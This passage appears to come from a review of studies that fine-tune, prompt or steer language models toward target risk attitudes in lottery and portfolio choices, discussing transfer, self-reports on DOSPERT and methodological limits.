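Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by these standard errors both fall just outside, though by too little to matter in practice. The larger limitation is that training and testing used the same kind of choice. A model could reach the almost risk-neutral target by learning to ignore the stated standard deviation. That would not help with a coin flip or an insurance policy whose description doesn't include one. They leave transfer beyond portfolios as an open question.

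Wang and colleagues tested transfer more widely. They trained six models to choose between two lotteries according to a target utility function, ranging from strongly risk-seeking to risk-averse. Their best method, direct preference optimisation, makes the target choice more probable relative to the alternative. The trained models made the target choice in 85% to 98% of new pairs, and in 71% to 94% of choices among four lotteries, where chance is 25%. As with their fitted utility functions, they did not compare the models with an agent that always maximises expected value, which might also do much better than chance.

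Prompts were less effective at changing lottery choices. Adding up to 40 example choices to the prompt did not bring the models closer to the target. However, prompts with a cautious or aggressive tone moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a financial questionnaire from 14.7 to 42.2. The two kinds of prompt are too different to compare directly, but a large change in a questionnaire score does not establish that a prompt can control choices.

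Fine-tuning also changed the models' self-reports. On DOSPERT, the model trained to be the most risk-seeking scored highest on willingness to take financial risks. Differences between the trained models were smaller for ethical, health, recreational and social risks, so the change was mostly confined to the domain of the training data. The most risk-seeking model also rated risks as less serious than the other models did, so its training may have changed its perception of risk as well as its tolerance for it.

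Fine-tuning a model on choices may affect its self-reports more than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Steering vectors built from a model's own choices had almost no such effect. Training may strengthen a weak link between behaviour and self-description, so the steering results may not hold for a model trained to have a particular risk attitude.

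Ouyang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest made them less willing to take risks in a self-rating, a bet, a menu of gambles and an investment choice. In three of these four tasks, however, a more cautious answer is also a smaller number.
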